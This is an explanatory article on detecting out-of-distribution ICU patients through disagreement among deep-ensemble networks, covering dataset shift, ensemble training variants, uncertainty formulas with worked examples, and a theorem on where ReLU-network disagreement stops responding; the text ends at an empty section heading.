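# Ensemble disagreement as a signal of out-of-distribution patients in clinical prediction models

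## What is an out-of-distribution patient, and why should a clinical model flag one?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of a health outcome for a patient, such as death in hospital, from data like age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Its developers fit it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. A new patient is in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same population and recording process as those records, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if either differs. The model returns a probability in both cases, and clinicians can't tell from the probability alone whether the patient is OOD. One proposed remedy is to train an ensemble of several neural networks for the same task, compare their predictions for each patient, and treat wide disagreement as a warning that the patient may be OOD.

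The COVID-19 pandemic showed on a large scale what can happen when models give no warning about unfamiliar patients. In early 2020, intensive care units (ICUs) had models for predicting the risk of death, but none was based on patients with the new disease. Endo, Ohbe and colleagues (2021), in *Conventional risk prediction models fail to accurately predict mortality risk*, applied four pre-pandemic models, none of them a neural network, to 444 COVID-19 patients in 40 Japanese ICUs. One was APACHE II, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs and laboratory values, age and chronic illness. Its average predicted risk of death was 29.8%, but 15.5% of the patients died in hospital. In a British study that Endo and colleagues cite, APACHE II predicted too few deaths among patients with comparable scores, so halving every estimate would not have been a safe correction.

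The four models also ranked the patients poorly, with task AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.72. The task AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How a network arrives at a confident number

A neural classifier passes a patient's data through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. For a yes-or-no outcome the last layer produces a single number, the logit *z*, which stands for the log-odds of the outcome. The sigmoid function then converts it to a probability:

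p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of −5 gives 0.7%. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the recorded outcomes. This hardly constrains the output for combinations of inputs that no training patient had.

A logistic model can become more certain as an input moves further outside the range of its training data. Suppose a made-up model has the logit −3 + 0.8 × lactate, where lactate is a blood measurement that rises when tissues run short of oxygen. A patient with a lactate of 2 gets a logit of −1.4 and a risk of 20%, while a very sick patient with a lactate of 8 gets a risk of 97%. If a nurse drops the decimal point and enters the first patient's 2.0 as 20, the logit becomes 13 and the risk rounds to 100%, although perhaps no training patient had a lactate near 20.

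*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) describes the same effect in real networks, which have many more inputs. A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each outcome, and those regions can extend indefinitely beyond the training data. Predicted probabilities are near 50% close to the border between regions and near 0 or 1 deep inside them, whether or not any training data lie there. A network's confidence therefore depends on how far a patient is from the border between "dies" and "survives", not on how far the patient is from the training data.

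### What counts as out-of-distribution

Much of the evidence about unfamiliar patients comes from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2016) describes 53,423 adult stays from 2001 to 2012, and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2024) extends the collection, with 94,458 stays from 2008 to 2022. The other main source is eICU, described in *eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson et al., 2019), which covers more than 200,000 admissions to 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015.

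Whether a patient is OOD depends on the model's training data. A COVID-19 patient is OOD for any model trained on MIMIC-III, which stops in 2012. The same patient may be in-distribution for a model trained on the current MIMIC-IV, which includes the pandemic years.

Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs in the training data and q(x) their distribution among new patients. Ulmer and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any difference between p(x) and q(x). Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, also require that the link between inputs and outcome stay the same, so that a patient with given readings has the same risk in both populations. That condition often fails in medicine. The British and Japanese COVID-19 patients had similar APACHE II scores, yet the Japanese patients died less than half as often. A warning score calculated from a patient's inputs can detect unusual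 inputs, but it won't change if ordinary-looking readings come to carry a different risk.

Patient data can shift away from a model's training data in several ways, and the best documented is a move to a new hospital. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, took a neural network for ICU mortality trained on MIMIC-IV and applied it unchanged elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.942 on MIMIC-IV (inflated because most of the test stays were also in the training data), 0.868 in Bern, 0.834 on eICU and 0.489 in Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing. After checking the units and coding of the Amsterdam inputs, they attributed the drop there to real differences in the patients and in how staff measured them. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine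 learning models in healthcare*, moved models between a Dresden hospital and MIMIC-IV and found that complex models lost more performance than simple ones.

Patient data normally differ between hospitals. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compares 48 measurements across MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Bern database. Between any two databases, 18 to 29 measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. With samples this large, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the count is not a direct measure of harm.

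A hospital's data can also change over time, when staff change a treatment protocol, admit a different mix of patients or replace their software. In 2008 the MIMIC hospital replaced its ICU record system, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045 (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*). A model that reads raw codes would no longer find heart rate in the column it had been trained on, because the values now went into a column it had never used. For one type of model, a random forest, the AUROC for predicting mortality fell by as much as 0.29. When Nestor and colleagues grouped the old and new codes under shared clinical concepts, the fall shrank to 0.06, so most of it came from the new codes rather than from changes in the patients, who had barely changed.

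New diseases are the third way patients can become out-of-distribution. To test a detector before a new disease appears, researchers have to simulate one. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, compared 130 real COVID-19 patients with older records from an Amsterdam ICU. Where no such group exists, they advise leaving patients with a particular diagnosis out of the training data and including them at test time. Ulmer and colleagues did this with epilepsy, thyroid disorders and other conditions.

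The last category is corrupted values, like the mistyped lactate. Some are deliberate. To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues shifted the birth dates of MIMIC-III patients over 89, so these patients appear in the database with ages above 300. A model that uses the recorded ages without checking them will still calculate a risk for these patients.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how far they depart from the training data, from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble it, to far-OOD inputs, which differ grossly. The distinction is clearest in medical images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) start with a classifier that separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. Their near-OOD set includes brains with stroke damage or tumours, and their far-OOD set consists of MRI scans of the heart and abdomen. Patient records have no agreed boundary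 between the two. A newborn would be towards the far end for a model meant for adults, while an adult admitted for planned surgery would be near-OOD for a model trained only on emergencies. Zadorozhny and colleagues concentrate on near-OOD patients because they are harder to detect and more likely to appear.

Fields define "OOD" differently, which makes results harder to compare. Image research often reserves the term for semantic shift, where an image belongs to a class absent from the training data. *COOkeD* (2025), a method for image classifiers, treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because a good classifier should handle them. This convention makes little sense for a mortality model, since death and survival are the only possible classes. Studies of patient records therefore count covariate-shifted patients as OOD. Gutbrod and colleagues put covariate-shifted images, such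 as those from a different scanner, in a separate category, but argue that a medical detector should also be tested on its ability to detect them. Some cases are still hard to categorize. A CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease has the same label as an MRI scan of that patient, so by the strict rule it is only covariate-shifted. Gutbrod and colleagues class it as near-OOD because a classifier trained on MRI can't reasonably be expected to interpret it.

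### Two patients with a risk of 50%

Suppose a network assigns a 50% risk of death to two patients. The first belongs to a group of thousands of training patients, of whom half died and half lived, for reasons the records do not capture. The second has a condition that no training patient had, and the network's weighted sums happened to produce a logit of zero.

The first patient's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance or unmeasured causes, and more data of the same kind would leave the estimate at 50%. The second patient's uncertainty is mostly epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and records of a few hundred similar patients might move the estimate to 5% or 90%. A doctor can treat the first estimate as a fair statement of the odds but should look for other evidence about the second patient. With a single network, the doctor can't tell the two cases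 apart. This is more dangerous when the predicted risk is a reassuring 2%, because doctors are less likely to question a low number.

If developers retrain the network from a different random starting point, the first patient's risk should stay close to 50% because thousands of records constrain it. The second patient's risk lacks that constraint and may change. Kompa and colleagues show this variation with simpler models, fitting logistic regressions to 1,000 random resamples of a heart-disease dataset. They followed two patients with estimated risks of 55% and 65%. The standard deviation across the models was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. Both patients came from the same dataset as the training records, so a wide spread can also occur in-distribution where data are sparse. Kompa and colleagues expect more unusual patients to stand out further, such as someone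 with mirrored organs when a model locates organs on MRI scans, but this needs testing. The next section gives the formulas that turn this spread into a score.

### Measuring whether a detector works

To test a detector, Zadorozhny and colleagues train it on ID patients, then score held-out ID patients and a chosen OOD group. They label the ID patients 0 and the OOD patients 1 and compute an AUROC. This detection AUROC is the chance that a random OOD patient scores higher than a random ID patient.

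If four ID patients have scores of 2, 3, 5 and 9, and two OOD patients have scores of 4 and 12, there are eight possible pairs of one ID and one OOD patient. The OOD patient with a score of 12 scores higher than all four ID patients, and the one with a score of 4 scores higher than two of them, so the detection AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. A detector that scored at random would get about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 is worse than useless in practice, because it means the detector systematically scores OOD patients as more familiar than ID patients.

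The AUROC describes a ranking, but ward staff need a yes or no for each patient, so somebody has to choose a detection threshold above which the system raises a flag. With a threshold of 6 in the example, the system flags one of the two OOD patients and raises one false alarm among the four ID patients. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches both OOD patients but raises the false alarms to two. No threshold is inherently right, but a common convention, which Gutbrod and colleagues also use, is to set it so that 95% of ID inputs are not flagged and then report how many OOD inputs also go unflagged. This is practical because a hospital can set the threshold from its own past patients, without examples of OOD patients.

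Detection AUROC and task AUROC can vary independently. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted MIMIC-III and eICU patients in the same space, the two groups hardly overlapped, yet mortality models trained on one database performed well on the other. A perfect detector would have flagged every transferred patient, even though the predictions were about as good as on the original database. *Predicting lethal courses in critically ill COVID-19 patients* describes a similar case, in which a decision-tree model trained on 718 patients with other viral pneumonias reached a task AUROC of 0.86 on 1,054 COVID-19 patients, against 0.63 for APACHE II. So a model is not necessarily wrong about an unfamiliar patient, and how often flagged predictions are wrong is a separate question for the clinic.

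The argument for flagging patients anyway is that a detection score needs no outcomes and is available as soon as the patient's data are. Pardo and colleagues could discover the failure in Amsterdam because the database already recorded who had died. A hospital that installs a model doesn't yet know what will happen to its current patients, and it may need weeks or months of outcomes before it can see a fall in task AUROC.

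## How is disagreement in an ensemble turned into a score?

To calculate a warning score, developers train the ensemble's member networks, then reduce the networks' predictions for each patient to one number. Most follow the training method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which was meant as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Bayesian networks learn a probability distribution for every weight instead of a single value, and are harder to implement and slower to train.

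### The deep-ensemble recipe

The method starts with an ordinary network and a loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, which means the network gets the lowest average loss by predicting the true probability. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is one. For a patient with predicted risk p, it equals −ln p if the patient died and −ln(1 − p) if the patient survived. If 30% of a group of similar patients die, predicting 30% for everyone gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% and 0.76 for predicting 10%.

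The remaining steps are:

1. Make K copies of the network and give each one its own random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend K = 5.
2. Train each copy separately on the full training set. Training goes through the patients in small batches, and each copy gets its batches in a different random order.
3. For a new patient, run all K networks and average their probabilities.

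Developers can make the members of an ensemble differ by changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, did this with networks that estimate how likely a clinician is to choose each treatment. This works because many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and training settles on one near its starting point. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that random starting points gave less correlated members than methods that sample several networks from around one trained solution.

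The original method also has an optional step, adversarial training. It shifts each input value by 1% of its range, in whichever direction increases the loss, and trains the network on both the original and shifted values. This smooths the predictions, so that nearly identical patients get similar risks. In image tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

### Other ways to make members differ

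A bootstrapped ensemble also varies the training data. Each member gets its own sample of N patients, drawn at random with replacement from the N training patients, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given patient is left out is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% when N is large, so each member trains on about 63% of the patients. Ulmer and colleagues had about 14,800 training stays from MIMIC-III, so a standard bootstrap would give each member roughly 9,350 of them.

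Networks usually do better with more data, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports the same for networks that predict a quantity rather than a class. The bootstrapped ensemble's errors were 3% to 38% larger on all eight of its data sets. But when Ulmer and colleagues predicted hospital mortality, plain and bootstrapped ensembles had the same task AUROC of 0.847 on both MIMIC-III and eICU.

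The argument for bootstrapping is that a plain deep ensemble shows how much predictions depend on the seed, but not how much they would change if the hospital had admitted different patients. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both effects by training one ensemble on the full data and another on each of many resampled versions. With ensembles of 25, this takes 650 networks. On 50,000 small photographs, resampling added only 11% as much disagreement as the seeds did. On 900 images of skin lesions it added 66% as much, so a plain deep ensemble would miss about two-fifths of the total. A hospital with a few hundred training patients therefore has a reason to resample. Data set size may not fully explain the difference, though, because for the skin lesions Jain and Bates trained only two small layers on top of a fixed, pretrained network, so changing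 the seed varied less of the model.

Anchored ensembles correct a side effect of regularisation. Developers often add a penalty to the loss that pulls every weight towards zero, to stop the network from fitting noise, but in an ensemble this penalty pulls all the members towards the same solution. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, pull each member towards its own random point instead. Before training they draw a complete set of weights for each member, called its anchor, from a distribution of plausible weights with standard deviation σ. Member i, with weights θᵢ and anchor aᵢ, then minimises

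lossᵢ = average cross-entropy + (1/N) × Σ (θᵢ − aᵢ)² / (2σ²)

where the sum runs over all the weights. Some weights have almost no effect on the prediction for any training patient. The first term exerts no pull on them, so they settle at their anchors, which differ from member to member. These same weights can affect the prediction for a patient outside the range of the training data, and there the members will disagree.

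Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five to classify photographs of clothing, then tested them on images of noise. When members had the usual penalty pulling their weights towards zero, 14% of the noise images got a probability of at least 90% for some class. The figure was 4.5% with no penalty and 0.6% with anchors. Anchoring can reduce accuracy somewhat. In Ulmer and colleagues' mortality task, the anchored ensemble had an AUROC of 0.837 on MIMIC-III and 0.832 on eICU, compared with 0.847 for the other ensembles.

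Developers can also mix architectures, for example by combining a network that processes hourly measurements in sequence with one that uses only their averages and extremes. The members then differ in the patterns they can represent. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) uses the term "deep ensemble" only for members with the same structure, which excludes mixed ensembles. The spread of a mixed ensemble is harder to interpret, because one member that always predicts higher risks than the others will widen the spread for familiar patients too.

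Cross-validation produces an ensemble as a by-product. In five-fold cross-validation, developers divide the training patients into five parts and train five networks, each on a different four parts, then test each network on the part left out of its training. Researchers have tested such ensembles on medical images. The networks differ in their seeds and in part of their training data, but any two share three of the five parts. Since four of the five networks trained on each patient, the hospital must set its detection threshold on patients from outside all five parts.

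Monte Carlo dropout is the substitute for an ensemble that takes the least computation to train, because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, perhaps a third of them, at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on any single unit. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same patient through the network many times, with different units missing each time. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, treat the results as samples from an approximate Bayesian network. But the spread of the results depends partly on the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that if developers don't tune this rate to the training data, the spread cannot be a sensible estimate of the uncertainty that the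 data leave.

Snapshot ensembles also come from one training run. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, repeatedly falls and jumps back up, and the developer saves copies of the network along the way.

### The formulas

Let p₁, …, p_K be the members' predicted probabilities of death for one patient. Their mean is the ensemble's prediction:

m = (1/K) Σ pᵢ

The simplest measure of disagreement is the ensemble standard deviation:

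s = √[ (1/K) Σ (pᵢ − m)² ]

Some authors divide by K − 1 instead of K, which raises every score from a five-member ensemble by 12%. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a threshold set under one convention will be wrong under the other. This is an easy mistake to make because the Python libraries NumPy and pandas use different conventions by default. For tasks with more than two classes, *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) averages the variance s² over the classes. With two classes, averaging changes nothing because the probability of survival, 1 − p, varies exactly as much as the probability of death, p.

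A second option is to measure the spread before the sigmoid function squeezes the logits into probabilities. Each member's logit is zᵢ = ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)], and the variance of the logit is

v = (1/K) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

where z̄ is the mean logit. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, argues for logits because probabilities are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. On image tests, Raina's logit scores did better than mutual information, defined below, or equally well. These tests used Bayesian networks with 500 samples each, and one of the scores takes the logarithm of the winning class's logit. That would not carry over directly to a mortality model with a single logit, which is negative for every patient with a risk below 50%.

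The remaining scores use entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is when its probability is p:

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when p is 0.5. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Three quantities follow from it:

- Predictive entropy, h(m), is the entropy of the averaged prediction and measures total uncertainty.
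- Average member entropy, (1/K) Σ h(pᵢ), measures how uncertain the members are individually, and serves as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.
- Mutual information, h(m) − (1/K) Σ h(pᵢ), is the difference between the two and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Mutual information measures how much we would learn from a patient's outcome about which ensemble member is right. Suppose five members predict a patient's risk of death as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each starts with a 20% chance of being the correct model. If the patient dies, Bayes' rule lowers the first member's chance to 4% and raises the last member's to 36%. If the predictions had ranged from 0.48 to 0.52, the chances would have moved only to between 19.2% and 20.8%, and we would have learned almost nothing about which member is right.

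Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also propose a disagreement score, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each member's prediction to the ensemble's average prediction. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The sum equals the mutual information times the number of members, so both scores rank patients in the same order.

### Four patients

Suppose an ensemble of five gives these predictions:

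- Patient A: 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12
- Patient B: 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52
- Patient C: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9
- Patient D: 0.999 from all five

Dividing by 5 throughout gives the following scores, with the entropies and mutual information in nats.

| Patient | Mean | Standard deviation | Logit variance | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
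| A | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.0011 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.283 | 2.218 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.180 |
| D | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |

The mean prediction is 50% for both B and C, so it can't separate them, and neither can predictive entropy, which depends only on the mean. The other measures can, because they reflect how much the members disagree. All the members predict a probability near 50% for B, while for C some predict almost certain survival and others almost certain death. C's standard deviation is 20 times B's.

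The predictions for patients A and B have the same standard deviation, but mutual information and logit variance both rank A higher, because a gap of four percentage points is a larger disagreement when the risk is about 10% than when it is about 50%. A's predictions range from 8% to 12%, so the odds of death differ by a factor of 1.57 between the lowest and highest. B's range from 48% to 52%, and the odds differ by a factor of only 1.17.

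No score flags D. All three measures of disagreement are zero, and D has the lowest predictive entropy of the four patients. Not flagging D is correct if D is a typical patient who is almost certain to die, but a mistake if D is unlike anyone in the training data and all five networks are wrong in the same way.

Members' predictions for patients like D may look identical only because of rounding. Members with logits of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 all give a risk above 99.99%, and the standard deviation of their probabilities is less than 0.00001. Their logit variance is 2, almost as high as C's. A hospital that uses the logit score has to store the logits, because it can't recover them from rounded probabilities.

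### Why mutual information ranks A above B

For two classes, mutual information is approximately the variance of the probability divided by 2m(1 − m). To derive this, approximate the entropy curve near the mean with a Taylor expansion:

h(pᵢ) ≈ h(m) + h′(m)(pᵢ − m) + ½ h″(m)(pᵢ − m)²

The second derivative of the entropy is h″(m) = −1 / [m(1 − m)]. Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, and turns the squared deviations into the variance s². The average member entropy is then about h(m) − s² / [2m(1 − m)]. Subtracting it from the predictive entropy h(m) leaves

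mutual information ≈ s² / [2m(1 − m)]

The score is 0.0002 / 0.18, or 0.0011, for A and 0.0002 / 0.5, or 0.0004, for B. The same spread gives a higher score when the average risk is close to 0 or 1. Jain and Bates credit the two-class form to the physicist David MacKay, who published it in 1992.

Smith and Gal had used a different expansion to explain why variance can stand in for mutual information. With two classes, their expansion gives 2s², which matches the formula above at m = 0.5 but would give A and B the same score. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy itself for any number of classes. They divide each class's variance by its mean probability, sum over the classes, and halve the result. With two classes, this reduces to the formula above.

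The approximation is less accurate when the members are far apart. For C it gives 0.16 instead of 0.18. If four members predict 0.01 and the fifth predicts 0.50, it gives 0.20 instead of 0.16. Toure and Stephens propose checking for such lopsided cases by comparing the next term of the expansion with the one the formula keeps. The approximation is useful for showing how the scores are related, but it isn't needed in practice because the exact mutual information takes no more computing.

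Near the members' mean predicted risk m, a small change in the logit changes the probability by about m(1 − m) times as much. The standard deviation s of the members' probabilities is therefore roughly m(1 − m) × √v, where v is the variance of their logits. If the logits have a standard deviation of 0.2, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.05 when the mean risk is 50%, but only 0.002 when it is 1%.

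The standard deviation of the members' predictions is also limited for low-risk patients. If five members predict an average risk of 1%, they disagree most when one predicts 5% and the other four predict zero. The standard deviation is then 0.02, so a threshold of 0.05 could never flag such a patient. Mutual information is also limited when the average risk is near 0% or 100%, because it can't exceed the predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal point out.

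### How many members are enough?

Five predictions are a small sample for estimating spread. If C's ensemble had lacked the member that predicted 0.9, the standard deviation would have been 0.224 instead of 0.283. Without the member that predicted 0.5, it would have been 0.316.

Suppose thousands of members' predictions for a patient would follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. In 95% of cases, an ensemble of five would produce a score between 0.03 and 0.15, an ensemble of ten between 0.05 and 0.14, and an ensemble of 25 between 0.07 and 0.13. Two patients whose predictions are equally uncertain can get quite different scores from the same small ensemble. Small ensembles also underestimate the spread on average when the formula divides by K, the number of members, so a threshold chosen for five members will be too low for 25.

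These errors do not average out across a ward, because the same networks score every patient. If five networks happen to give similar predictions for patients with kidney failure, all those patients' scores will be too low.

Five members became the usual ensemble size mainly because five are enough for a good average prediction. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced top-1 error from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but ten networks reduced it only to 18.7%. An average stabilizes with fewer members than a measure of spread does, so this result is weak evidence of how many members a warning score needs. Pearce and colleagues used five to ten, and Jain and Bates used 25 for most tasks but only ten for ImageNet because of the computation required.

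### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computing as a single network, both to train and to make each prediction, and five times as much storage. Developers can train the members at the same time on separate machines, so training need not take longer. They have to repeat the training whenever they update the model.

Ensembles for hospital records need little extra computing. The network that Ulmer and colleagues chose for MIMIC-III had 588 inputs and a hidden layer of 30 units, or about 17,700 weights, and they trained all their models without graphics cards. They had trained 40 versions of the single network to choose its settings and reused those settings for the ensembles, so training five members would add five runs to those 40.

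The extra computing and storage matter more for images. One classifier in Pearce and colleagues' experiments had 9 million weights, so an ensemble of five would have 45 million. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training and storage but still requires repeated predictions, and 30 passes through one network take more computing than one pass through each of five.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention that memory can also be saved by distilling the ensemble, which means training one smaller network to imitate it. If that network learns only the averaged predictions, it loses the disagreement and returns 50% for both B and C.

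## Why would an ensemble disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and when does it not?

An ensemble's disagreement can warn of unfamiliar patients only if its members agree about familiar ones. Training pushes them to agree about familiar patients, because a network that predicts the wrong risk for thousands of similar patients has a high loss. For patients unlike any in the hospital's records, a wrong prediction adds nothing to the loss, so each member's prediction depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

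Suppose no training patient had a lactate above 10, and five hypothetical networks all give the logit for death as −3 + 0.8 × lactate up to that point. Above 10, the logit keeps rising in four of them, by 0.3 per unit of lactate, and falls by 0.3 per unit in the fifth. They have the same training loss because they differ only where there are no training patients. For a patient with a lactate of 30, four of them predict almost certain death and the fifth predicts a risk of 27%.

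### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule puts this argument in formal terms. It gives every possible set of weights w a probability in light of the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The prior, p(w), describes how plausible the weights were before anyone looked at the data. The product is the probability that a network with these weights assigns to the outcomes yᵢ of patients with inputs xᵢ. The result, p(w | D), is the posterior. A full Bayesian prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a realistic network, but a handful of draws from the posterior would approximate it, and the mutual information computed from them would estimate epistemic uncertainty.

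The members of a deep ensemble resemble draws from the posterior. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits Wilson and Izmailov with formalising this view in 2020. Training with a penalty on the weights leads each member to a peak of the posterior, and the ensemble averages over several peaks. These peaks are not random draws, however. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) points out that correct sampling needs extra random noise during training, which deep ensembles leave out. Two members can also end up at the same peak, because standard training does nothing to keep them apart. The Bayesian view therefore gives a reason to expect useful disagreement but does not guarantee it.

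### Why random starting points lead to different networks

The argument also assumes that training from different starting weights leads to different solutions. Fort and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Copies of one network saved during its training made similar predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights were about equally accurate, but their final weights were almost unrelated and they disagreed on many more photographs. The order of the training images also made networks differ, but the starting weights mattered more.

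Fort and colleagues then gave the CIFAR-10 classifiers photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured disagreement in groups of five networks by adding up each network's divergence from the group's average prediction. The total was 0.384 for independently trained networks, 0.153 for copies from a single training run, and 0.034 for networks sampled from a simple bell-shaped distribution around one solution, a common shortcut for Bayesian networks. The advantage of independent training was also larger on corrupted photographs than on clean ones.

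### When one measurement grows without limit

Ulmer and Cinà proved that for a large family of networks, disagreement stops responding once a single input becomes extreme. Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so every unit is either on or off. The proof has four steps:

1. As long as the same units stay on, the network only adds up weighted sums, so the logit is a linear function of the patient's data: z = v₁x₁ + … + v_Dx_D + a. Each on/off pattern has its own slopes v and its own constant a.
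2. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many patterns. Each pattern covers one region of the possible inputs, and the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.
3. Now let one feature grow while the others stay fixed. The patient moves along a straight line, which can't leave a convex region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the patient eventually enters one and stays there.
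4. In that last region, the logit changes by the same amount for every unit of the feature. Unless this slope is zero, the logit runs to plus or minus infinity, and the predicted probability settles at 1 or 0.

With several classes, each class has its own logit and slope. The theorem then requires every slope in the last region to be non-zero. If the slopes also differ between classes, one class receives all the probability.

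An ensemble has the same problem if each of its members meets the condition. The members have different regions, but each eventually reaches its last one, where its probability settles. Any score calculated from the probabilities then settles too. Ulmer and Cinà prove this for single-model confidence, predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance across members, so it also holds for the ensemble standard deviation.

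The five made-up networks show how this happens:

| Lactate | Risk from four members | Risk from the fifth | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 20 | 99.97% | 88.1% | 0.05 |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 26.9% | 0.29 |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 0.09% | 0.40 |
| 500 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 0.40 |

The score first rises with distance from the training data, as it should, but then stays at 0.40, so a physically impossible lactate of 500 gets the same score as a lactate of 50. If the fifth network's logit had risen like the others, the standard deviation would have stayed near 0 throughout. If three members had gone one way and two the other, it would have settled at 0.49. These three are the only final levels possible when all five members end at 0 or 1. Which one a patient gets depends on how training happened to set the slopes in a region without data.

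A score that settles at 0.40 would still exceed almost any detection threshold, so the theorem does not show that an ensemble always misses extreme inputs. It misses them when its members agree. Suppose each member had an independent 90% chance of a rising logit. All five logits would then rise together 59% of the time, and the patient would go unflagged. Agreement is likely in practice because all the members learn from the same data that higher lactate means higher risk. The theorem could explain an earlier experiment in which Ulmer and colleagues scaled up single measurements of intensive-care patients.

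The condition on the slopes can fail near a decision boundary, the line where a classifier's preferred class changes. If the boundary runs parallel to the axis of the growing feature, increasing that feature does not change the prediction, so the slope is zero. In one of Ulmer and Cinà's two-feature examples, about 6% of the plotted points lay in regions with a zero slope. With a zero slope, the logit no longer depends on the feature, so the score still stops changing, but at an intermediate risk instead of 0% or 100%.

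Ulmer and Cinà also plotted the scores on a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents. A plain ensemble gave large open-ended areas of constant score. This problem was much smaller with an anchored ensemble, whose members each stay close to their own random point. Ulmer and Cinà attribute the difference to the anchored ensemble's more diverse members.

The theorem does not cover the variance of the logits, which behaves differently. Far from the data, each logit changes linearly with distance, so the standard deviation of the logits grows in proportion to distance unless the members' slopes are equal. In the example, it is 9.6 at a lactate of 50 and 118 at a lactate of 500. It would grow even if all five logits were rising, as long as they rose at different rates. However, logits can also spread out for familiar patients with very high or very low risks.

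### Which networks fall outside the theorem

The theorem covers only networks with piecewise linear units. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it extends to GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that behaves the same way for large inputs. The proof does not apply to transformers, because they multiply and rescale their inputs. Older networks often use tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 or 1. As a feature grows, the logit of such a network also levels off, so the score settles at a fixed value, though for a different reason. The fact that the theorem does not cover a network is therefore no evidence that its disagreement keeps growing with distance.

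The theorem applies most directly to laboratory values and vital signs, because diagnosis codes, yes-or-no answers and pixel brightness cannot grow without limit. Extreme laboratory values and vital signs usually come from typing errors or wrong units. For example, a result for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is about 88 times larger in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre. A hospital could catch most such errors by checking each value against a plausible range.

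### Between two groups of patients

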